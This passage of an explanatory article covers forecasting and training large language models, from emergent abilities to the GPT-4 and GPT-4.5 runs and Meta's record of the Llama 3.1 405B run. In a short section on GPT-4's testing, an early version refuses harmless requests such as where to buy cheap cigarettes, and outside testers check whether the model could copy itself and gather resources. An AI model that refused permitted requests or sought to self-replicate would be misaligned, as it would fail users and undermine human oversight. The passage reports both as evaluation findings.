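| Eight examples with reasoning | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

So a weaker version of the claim is true. The 2020 model solved 44.3% of the problems when it was given the right examples, against 3.3% when it got only the question. The examples didn't change its parameters, so pretraining must already have given it most of what it needed. Adding "Let's think step by step" got it to only 19%, and most of the increase from there to 78.7% came from whatever OpenAI did to the later model. The table doesn't show whether the later model had gained a new ability or had become more likely to use an old one.

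Reynolds and McDonell had proposed the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" in 2021, as Kojima and colleagues acknowledge, but hadn't measured its effect across tests. With that prompt, text-davinci-002 scores 72.2%. The discovery may have taken so long partly because the ability didn't show in small models. Given eight examples that included reasoning, the versions of GPT-3 with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters solved 4.3%, 1.8% and 6.3% of the problems. A developer that tried the method on one of these versions would have had little reason to try it on the largest one.

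### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes this combination as a general property of large models. Their loss over a broad body of text follows a scaling law, but their particular abilities are hard to foresee. The paper warns that companies have a reason to pay for a bigger model, because they can reliably forecast that it will be better in general, but can't tell in advance what abilities they will be releasing.

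Both halves of the claim can be true because the loss is an average over billions of very different tokens. Addition problems make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so if a model suddenly learned to add, its overall loss would hardly change.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called these surprising abilities emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller models don't, so nobody can predict them simply by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They also asked whether even larger models would have more emergent abilities.

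In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps were a "mirage" caused by the way researchers score the answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. A model that gets nine digits out of ten right scores the same as one that gets none. If the correct answer has k tokens and the model's average loss on those tokens is L, then its chance of producing the whole answer when it samples one token at a time is

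chance = e^(−k × L)

Suppose the first model in a series gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, and each later model raises that probability by 0.1.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss on the answer | Whole answer right, 3 tokens | Whole answer right, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 51.2% | 10.7% |
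| 0.9 | 0.11 | 72.9% | 34.9% |

Judged by the ten-token answers, the first three models look useless and the fifth seems to have acquired a new skill. Measuring the loss on the correct answers would have shown steady progress from the start.

This can explain at least some of GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, because Brown and colleagues counted only exact answers. If a three-digit sum is treated as three independent guesses at a digit, GPT-3's score of 80.2% means it got each digit right 93% of the time, and the smaller model's score of under 10% means it did so less than 46% of the time. Measured per digit, the jump shrinks from at least eightfold to about twofold, which is still large. But GPT-3 was also more than 13 times the size of the next-largest model in the series, and a few models of intermediate size might have shown a gradual improvement.

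One objection to the mirage argument is that some tasks may be impossible for a small model, however they are scored. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that takes a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. The paper calls this "a very strong counterargument" to Schaeffer and colleagues. It counts strongly against the claim that every jump comes from the scoring, but is much weaker as an explanation of any particular jump in a real model. GPT-3 had 96 layers and the 13-billion-parameter model had 40, but the result for the retrieval problem doesn't establish whether addition needs more than 40.

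The dispute over emergent abilities has outlasted the models that started it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still has a section on whether they exist, and it describes them as hard to predict from smaller models.

The jump in the MultiArith results depends on the prompt. When Kojima and colleagues gave the four sizes of GPT-3 only the question, all of them scored between 1.3% and 3.3%. When the prompt included examples with worked reasoning, the largest model scored far above the others. So whether an ability is emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition depends partly on which prompts the testers thought to try.

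Better scoring helps a developer only with a task that somebody has already chosen and can measure on small models, so it doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI later used this approach to forecast some of GPT-4's programming results. In 2020, the team would also have had to think of asking GPT-3 for its reasoning.

### Measuring later gains in compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collected published results on five kinds of technique for improving a finished model without another pretraining run: tools such as a web browser, better prompts, programs that call the model repeatedly, methods for choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on newly generated data. The gains were on different tests, so the researchers converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which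 training compute would have to grow to improve the score as much as the technique does.

If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points on some test and a new prompt adds 15, the prompt's compute-equivalent gain is 10^(15/20), or about 5.6. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

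Using five times as much compute would raise the cost of the hypothetical $139 million run to $695 million. A technique that gave the same improvement for 1% of the original cost would cost $1.4 million. Savings like these give a developer good reason to keep working on a model after pretraining ends.

The unit works only for tests on which scores rise with compute. Without reasoning, GPT-3's MultiArith scores barely changed across a 500-fold range of model sizes, so any estimate of how much extra compute would have matched the effect of adding reasoning to the examples would be close to meaningless. A gain on one measure is also weak evidence of gains on others. Raters preferred the small InstructGPT to a larger model whose pretraining took about 135 times as much compute, which implies a gain of more than a hundredfold, but only in satisfying those raters on those prompts. The techniques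 in the survey help with different tasks, so their gains can't simply be multiplied together.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used the same unit to measure the gain from training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It estimated how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's first such model. On two sets of mathematics problems and one set of difficult science questions, the gain for early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly ten times the compute. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, growth in pretraining compute alone would have taken about 17 months to produce the same gain.

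## GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 (2022–2025): what was forecast before the run and what was learned after

While outside researchers were still finding new abilities in GPT-3, OpenAI was trying to make its next model predictable. It used models trained with a tiny fraction of the compute to forecast GPT-4's final loss and most of its results on one programming test. GPT-4.5, which took roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, raised the problem that a developer can predict fairly well how much a bigger run will improve a model and still not know whether spending the money another way would improve it more.

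### GPT-4's calendar and cost

*GPT-4*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, says the company spent two years rebuilding its training software and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. About a year before the announcement, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on the new system as a "test run" and fixed the bugs it found. The GPT-4 run was then unusually stable for OpenAI. The other dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks.

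| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Most of the training text ends here |
| About March 2022 | OpenAI trains GPT-3.5 as a test run |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers |
| December 2022 | An early version takes a biology olympiad exam |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI's staff try to provoke harmful behaviour in the launch version |
| 14 March 2023 | Release |

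OpenAI didn't publish the run's start date, but the gap between the training data cutoff and the end of training suggests that the run took well under eleven months.

OpenAI spent about six months of the wait before GPT-4's release fine-tuning the model to be safer and easier to use, according to Ryan Lowe, who co-led its alignment team (Fortune, 2023). More than 50 outside experts tested it for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI turned some of their findings into training data. The experts used a version that already had some fine-tuning, because they had found the base model too hard to use. OpenAI therefore had to start fine-tuning before these testers could learn much about what pretraining had produced.

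One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching chemistry papers, looking up molecules and checking whether a supplier sold them. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that anyone could buy. OpenAI warned that the same method might find substitutes for dangerous compounds. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found it ineffective. But the centre couldn't fine-tune the model and didn't have access to the final version, which could process longer texts and was better at solving some problems.

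Fine-tuning also caused faults that OpenAI had to correct. One early version, for example, refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade answers during reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. OpenAI reports that the released model complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run cost $40 million and that hardware for the whole development cost $90 million. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, so developing GPT-4 cost roughly $140 million to $190 million, including staff. These estimates rely on second-hand reports of the chips and training time, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

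### Forecasting the loss

Developers usually improve a model's settings by trying several and keeping the best. For a run the size of GPT-4's this is too expensive, so OpenAI looked for training methods that behave the same way at every scale. To check that it had succeeded, it fitted a curve to the final losses of small models and extended it to GPT-4:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c come from the fit. The exponent b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The largest model in the fit used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. At the same cost per operation as the $40 million run, that model cost about $4,000.

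Extending a curve that far is risky, even when it fits the small runs well. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above a floor of 1.0 by a fifth. A second team assumes there is no floor and draws its curve through the smallest and largest of the small runs.

| Compute, as a share of the final run | Loss with a floor of 1.0 | Loss forecast without a floor |
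|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 2.60 | 2.63 |
| 1/100,000 | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| 1/10,000 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 1 (the final run) | 1.42 | 1.20 |

The curves differ by at most about 0.03 on the small runs, a gap the second team could easily take for noise. At full size they differ by 0.22, so the second team expects the typical probability of the correct token to be about 25% higher than it turns out to be.

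OpenAI included a floor in its curve, and GPT-4's final loss landed very close to that curve. The company measured the loss on its own internal program code, which wasn't in the training data, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any results from it. That was too late to inform the decision to start, but it gave engineers a value to compare with the measured loss. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off its chart, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

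### Forecasting programming scores, and failing to forecast others

A loss on program code doesn't tell a customer whether the model can write a program. OpenAI therefore tried to forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in the language Python. A model can attempt each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. For a group of problems, the company found that the following relation held approximately:

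average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants from the fit. The logarithm lets very low pass rates carry information. Suppose three small models have typical pass rates of 0.25%, 1.5% and 5.3%, and each used ten times as much compute as the one before. The values of −ln(pass rate) are about 6.0, 4.2 and 2.9, so each tenfold increase multiplies the value by 0.7. After another thousandfold increase it is about 1.0, which corresponds to a pass rate of 36%. A team that tried each problem only once would have seen almost nothing but failures from the small models.

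The largest model OpenAI used for this forecast was trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended, using only information from before the run. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one whose chart OpenAI published. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, with the main exception being the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

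The method works only if every model in the fit can solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts. It therefore excludes problems that small models can't solve, which are the ones where a large model might show a new ability.

OpenAI also gave an example in which extrapolating from smaller models would have wrongly predicted a decline in GPT-4's performance. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, called hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. Suppose a man accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10, and happens to win. He was still wrong to accept, but in every example in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost. GPT-4 reversed the trend among smaller models, whose accuracy had fallen with size, perhaps because the larger of them were quicker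 to pick up the false pattern that winners had decided well.

After training GPT-4, OpenAI checked for leaked test questions and found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, had accidentally got into the training text, so it dropped those results. The GPT-3 team had made a similar mistake, and in both cases OpenAI could only discount the affected scores.

### What fine-tuning changed

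OpenAI tested whether fine-tuning had made the model more capable by giving the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to both the base model and the fine-tuned one. The base model averaged 73.7% and the fine-tuned model 74.0%. Their scores differed widely on some exams, and the table shows a few of these in percent.

| Exam | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 |
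| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Some of this is luck, since the gain on the AMC 12 amounts to three of its 25 questions. The prompts also helped the base model, because they contained solved questions with explanations. OpenAI says that without such help, the base model may not recognize that it should answer. The near-equal averages therefore show that fine-tuning added little to what a good prompt could already bring out, but an ordinary user might still have got different answers from the two models. OpenAI considered the written parts of the exams too hard to compare fairly, because a model that follows instructions has an advantage there.

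On other tests, fine-tuning made a large difference. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The GPT-4 base model scored only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but the fine-tuned version scored much better.

Fine-tuning also made the model less well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are right. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model was close to perfectly calibrated and the fine-tuned model was clearly worse.

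This probably results from what each stage rewards. Suppose a particular answer is right 70% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 on such questions, while one that gives it 0.95 has an average loss of 0.93, because its loss is much larger on the 30% it gets wrong. So pretraining pushes the model towards accurate probabilities. In fine-tuning, human raters choose the answer they like better, which doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. A developer can find this damage only by testing the model before and after fine-tuning.

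### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes it as the company's largest model so far and its best for conversation, with broader knowledge and a better grasp of what users want. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz, a technology journalist, that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm".

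In April 2025 OpenAI published a conversation with members of the team that had pretrained GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes about the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that they couldn't have trained it on the same software as GPT-4. They had to train across more than one cluster and change how they managed the run's state (the parameters and other numbers that all the machines must keep consistent).

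To scale up another tenfold, the team wanted better fault tolerance, the ability to continue a run when parts of the system fail. If each chip failed once every five years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure about every four hours, and one of 100,000 every 26 minutes. A recovery method that takes half an hour would be tolerable on the smaller cluster but useless on the larger one, because chips would fail faster than the run could recover.

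According to the summary in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team planned the run at length but still met problems it hadn't expected at that scale. OpenAI had, by contrast, called the GPT-4 run stable. A test run like GPT-3.5 can uncover faults in new software, but it can miss faults so rare that they matter only when a run uses more machines.

The supply of text was another concern. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the team put much of its effort into learning more from limited new data and thought of pretraining as compression. Better prediction allows better compression because a program can store text in fewer bits by giving shorter codes to tokens with higher predicted probability. The average number of bits per token equals the loss divided by the natural logarithm of 2, so lowering the loss from 2.303 to 1.609 reduces the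 average from about 3.3 bits to 2.3.

People outside OpenAI disagreed about whether the run had been worth it. GPT-4.5 cost customers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. *GPT 4.5* concluded that the model didn't justify its running costs and called it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

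The blogger tmychow defended the scaling laws in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. He used eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months to estimate how test scores rise with compute, assuming that training methods had changed little in that time. He then extrapolated from GPT-4's scores to a model with ten times the compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend implied, or better.

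That comparison probably overstates how well the model did. OpenAI also had more than two years of better methods, and if training efficiency improves threefold a year, two years add another factor of nine in effective compute. GPT-4.5 should then have performed well above a trend that counts only compute. Still, its weak reception isn't evidence against scaling laws for loss, because those laws forecast how well a model predicts text, and customers were comparing its price and programming ability with those of other models.

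### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier whole-numbered GPT model had used about a hundred times as much as the one before it. Continuing that pattern with GPT-5 would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, which would cost the hypothetical developer with 50,000 chips $1.4 billion and take 19 months.

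Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning for reasoning then made fine-tuning much more productive, improving models about as much as using roughly ten times the pretraining compute would. In Epoch AI's example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer fine-tuning performs about as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind.

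Epoch AI uses the $200 million only as an illustration of GPT-4.5's cost. In a note to the same article, it says it expects the true cost to be more than twice that, slightly below Grok 4's $500 million.

Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself should have produced an even better model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't do this because it lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments. Each attempt in reinforcement learning takes more compute with a larger model. OpenAI also needed new tasks to train on, and Anthropic was ahead in programming. A smaller model was quicker to improve and cheaper to serve.

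The reduction in compute applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 may well have taken more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI expected the pause in growth to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers were able to increase the compute used for this kind of fine-tuning tenfold every four months. At that rate, fine-tuning that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches pretraining after eight months, and further increases are then expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

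The curve OpenAI used for GPT-4 describes models trained by the same method at different scales. Even a perfect forecast of GPT-4.5's loss would therefore have done little to help its planners predict that a new method would soon make a tenth of the pretraining sufficient.

### How far a forecast carries from loss to tasks

OpenAI's success with HumanEval might suggest that other tasks are just as predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They looked for a relation of the form

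score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

and found that only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or followed no trend at all.

The result can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Two groups of models, one trained on the text collection C4 and the other on RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, when researchers measured their loss on C4. When they measured it on program code instead, the C4 models seemed to do much better on the test for a given loss. RedPajama contains program code, so training on it probably lowered the models' loss on code without improving their common sense. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training text looked better.

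The details of a test can also affect the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and found that the groups' trends differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The first group had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probability that models place on wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the strongest wrong option 0.05, while a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability but gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast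 both probabilities.

The 39% figure comes from studies of small models, which perform close to chance on many tasks, so it isn't the chance that a frontier developer's forecast will succeed. OpenAI also chose its problems carefully, used a measure that registers rare successes, and trained its small models in the same way as GPT-4. Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice and allow that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. But a developer that picks the tasks it can forecast can say little in advance about the others, which may include the abilities it most needs to know about.

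A year later, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argued in *Small-Scale Experiments* that many scaling laws for loss had failed in small models because researchers hadn't tuned the hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a team chooses before a run. They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but one appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Their smallest models each train in under an hour on one chip, so at $2 an hour, trying 256 combinations at that size costs at most about $500.

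Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of random settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If that trend continues at much larger sizes, it helps explain how OpenAI could train GPT-4 without extensive tuning. Lourie and colleagues still warn that small errors add up when a team extends the curve to larger models, and they prefer to use small models to compare designs rather than to forecast the large model's exact loss.

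Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities whenever they reach the same loss, even if their size or design differs. This makes loss more useful in practice than the 39% might suggest. A team that keeps its data fixed can choose the design with the lower loss and expect better performance on tasks, even without knowing which abilities the final model will have. But developers usually change the data between generations, and then the same loss may come with different abilities.

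## Llama 3.1 405B (2024): the record of one training run

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training time. Sixteen months after GPT-4's release, Meta published all three for a model that performed about as well as GPT-4 in Meta's own tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained that model, Llama 3.1 405B, and counts the failures that occurred during training. Llama 3.1 405B was the largest of the models Meta released for download on 23 July 2024.

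The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. The run used up to 16,384 H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA gives the chip's peak as 989 trillion, so utilization was about 40%. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's description of the models, lists the chip-hours.

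| Way of counting | Chip-hours | Days on 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Compute divided by measured speed | 26.3 million | 67 |
| The same, if 10% of the time is lost | 29.2 million | 74 |
| Total that Meta reported | 30.8 million | 78 |

The formula's estimate is 15% below the reported total, and interruptions probably explain most of the gap. The formula also leaves out some of the computation needed to train on very long texts, and the reported total may include fine-tuning. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $62 million. A budget based on the measured speed, with no allowance for interruptions, would have been about $9 million too low.

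### Choosing the size and forecasting a test score

Meta chose the model's size by training small models on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. The largest budget was about 1/3,800 of the final run's, or some $14,000 at the same speed and price. At each budget, the team trained models of several sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses and took its lowest point as the best size. It then fitted a curve to the best number of training tokens for a compute budget C:

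tokens = 0.29 × C^0.53

From this, Meta calculated that it should train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. The exponent is close to one half, which is consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that model and data should grow about equally. A small change in the exponent changes the recommended number of tokens a lot. The constants as printed give only 10.5 trillion tokens, while an exponent of 0.538 would give 16.55 trillion. However, the parabolas became flatter as budgets grew, so a model somewhat above or below the best size would perform almost as well.

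Meta also wanted to forecast a test score. It used ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and made the forecast in two steps:

1. It measured the small models' loss on the correct answers and fitted a straight line relating that loss to training compute (on a logarithmic scale). Extending the line gave the loss to expect from the 405-billion-parameter model.
2. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions a model gets right. For this step it added the older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small ones and could show what happens at lower losses.

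The forecast was only slightly below the final model's score, a good result for an extrapolation across a factor of 3,800, especially since the Llama 2 models had different training data and a different tokenizer. But the ARC Challenge score was fairly easy to forecast, because the released model scored 96.9% and an S-shaped curve is nearly flat at that height. On a standard curve of this type, an error in the loss that would move a score from 50% to 62% would move a score of 95% only to 97%. One accurate forecast near the ceiling is therefore little evidence that scores on harder tests can be predicted, and Lourie and colleagues later found predictable trends on only 39% of the tasks they examined.

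### An interruption every three hours

During 54 days of pretraining, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the data. The other 419 were unexpected.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | 148 | 35% |
| Chip's main memory | 72 | 17% |
| Other chip problems | 48 | 11% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
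| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a machine | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

(The shares here come from the counts. Meta's paper prints 30.1% for faulty chips, which doesn't match its own count of 148 out of 419.)

The run had one unexpected interruption every three hours. With 16,384 chips, that is one for every 5.8 years of chip time, so the chips weren't especially unreliable. Meta (2024) explains in an engineering post that adding chips to a job makes a hardware interruption more likely.

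One failed chip can stop all the others because they work on each training step together. To resume, the system replaces or repairs the faulty machine, loads the latest checkpoint onto every chip and repeats the steps since that checkpoint was saved. Besides the parameters, the checkpoint has to contain the two running averages that Meta's training method keeps for each parameter and a record of which data has already been used. If each number takes four bytes, the parameters and averages alone take up almost five terabytes.

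Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If saving pauses training for s seconds, the team saves every t seconds, and a failure comes every M seconds on average, then

share of time lost ≈ s / t + t / (2M)

The second term assumes that a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when t = √(2 × s × M). If saving takes ten seconds and a failure comes every three hours, the team should save about every eight minutes, and would lose 4% of its time. If it saved once an hour, it would lose 17%, before counting the time to restart.

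Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, which left an average of less than 17 minutes for each of the 466 interruptions. The team achieved this by reducing the time needed for startup and saving, and by recording every exchange of data between chips so that engineers could quickly find the one that had stalled. Software handled almost all the restarts, and only three required substantial work by people.

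### Errors that don't stop the run

At $2 per chip per hour, a crash that stops training for 17 minutes wastes about $9,000 of chip time. A chip that keeps running but calculates wrongly can waste far more. The chips combine their results at every step, about every six seconds for most of this run, so one chip's errors soon affect the whole model. Every later checkpoint contains the damage, and engineers must work out when it began to know how far to go back. If they find the fault ten days late and have to repeat those days, they lose nearly $8 million.

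Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without an error message, so the count includes only the cases Meta detected.

Software can cause silent errors too. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a blog post based partly on a conversation with an unnamed person, points out that random errors tend to average out while errors in one direction accumulate. Rounding can cause errors in one direction. In a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. A program that adds up ten thousand ones in this format gets stuck there, at about a fifth of the right answer. Training adds up huge numbers of small adjustments, and Meta used a 32-bit format for these sums. It also fixed several numerical faults by comparing the loss under different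 ways of dividing the work among chips, which should all give the same result.

The same post repeats some unconfirmed stories about other models. In one, a rounding fault of this kind slowed GPT-4's training at first. OpenAI called the GPT-4 run unusually stable, so if the story is true, the fault may have come before the final run. In another, Meta's next model, Llama 4, disappointed because of how it assigned tokens to its sub-networks during training. The assignment of one token could reportedly depend on later tokens, which a model doesn't have when it generates text. The post gives a related explanation for problems with Google's Gemini 2 Pro.

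Whether or not the stories are true, a fault like that would be hard to spot from the loss. The loss might even fall, because information about later tokens can make the next token easier to predict.

Other problems only slowed the run. A single slow chip could hold up thousands of others while appearing to work normally. The cluster's speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat.

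### What Meta changed during the run

Meta saw few spikes (sudden jumps) in the loss and never had to intervene because training was diverging. It had chosen a standard design over a mixture of experts partly for stability. It also began with batches of 4 million tokens, which made early training more stable, then increased them to 8 million and, after 2.87 trillion tokens, to 16 million, which was more efficient.

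The team also changed the data. It added more non-English text, more mathematics and newer web pages, and cut back on sources it had come to consider poor. These changes may well have helped, but training the 405-billion-parameter model again without them to check would have been too expensive.

Near the end of the run, Meta trained the model to handle longer texts. Until then, the model had processed up to 8,000 tokens at a time, because part of the computation grows with the square of the length. The team raised this limit to 128,000 in six stages. Before each increase, it checked that the model had recovered its performance on short texts and could find a single fact hidden anywhere in a text of the new length. The six stages used about 800 billion tokens, roughly 5% of all the training tokens.

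Pretraining ended with annealing, in which the team steadily reduced the size of the adjustments to zero and gave the model more of the best data. The team then averaged several checkpoints from this phase to get the base model. Meta reported in its paper that annealing took 40 million tokens, but this is probably a misprint, because 40 million tokens is less than three batches.

Annealing is also a cheap way to test a data source. Meta took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and annealed it on 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the source it was testing. By the formula, each test takes about 1,300 chip-hours and costs less than $3,000.

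But results from small models can be misleading here too, because they may not hold for larger ones. When Meta annealed the 8-billion-parameter model on practice problems from two mathematics tests, its scores rose by 24.0% on one and 6.4% on the other. The same training barely improved the 405-billion-parameter model's scores, and Meta thought that model could already reason well enough without it.

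### Six rounds of fine-tuning

Meta fine-tuned the model in six rounds, which it describes as repetitions of one cycle. People compared answers from different versions of the model and often edited the better one. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The latest version of Llama then generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. The team used these answers, other synthetic data and a small amount of human writing as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

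The last step was direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Meta also tried a standard reinforcement learning method, but found that it needed more compute and gave worse results.

Each round added new comparisons and examples from a better model, and the team made the prompts harder as the model improved. The team could also correct faults visible only in the model's answers. The early training examples had too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so the team wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. In later rounds, it added instructions about tone and format when generating answers. For prompts in other languages, the team at first varied how much randomness the model used, which made some answers more creative but also caused the model to switch languages mid-answer. In the final round,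 the team kept the randomness constant.

Some of what Meta learned was about its own methods:

- Training the 405-billion-parameter model on code it had written itself didn't help, and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the code, showed the model the errors and let it try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.
- Keeping only the code examples that got perfect marks from an earlier Llama lowered test scores, because this removed too many of the hard problems. The team had to revise answers to the hardest ones and put them back.
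- Fine-tuning only on short texts badly damaged the ability to use long ones, which the model had just spent 800 billion tokens acquiring. The final data included long examples. They were only 0.11% of the total, but because each was so long they made up about 5% of the tokens.

The last of these is a good reason to repeat the pretraining tests after fine-tuning, even for abilities nobody meant to change.

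### Newer training reports

Several developers have since described training runs that used about as much text but much less compute. The table's compute figures come from the standard formula and count only active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 33 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
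| K2-Horizon, November 2026 | 24 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| AliceAI 80B, November 2026 | about 3 billion | 17.5 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |

All three newer models are mixtures of experts, the design that Meta had avoided. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports no loss spikes. So by 2025 a developer could train such a model steadily on as much text as Meta used for Llama, though this doesn't show how often a cluster as large as Meta's would fail.

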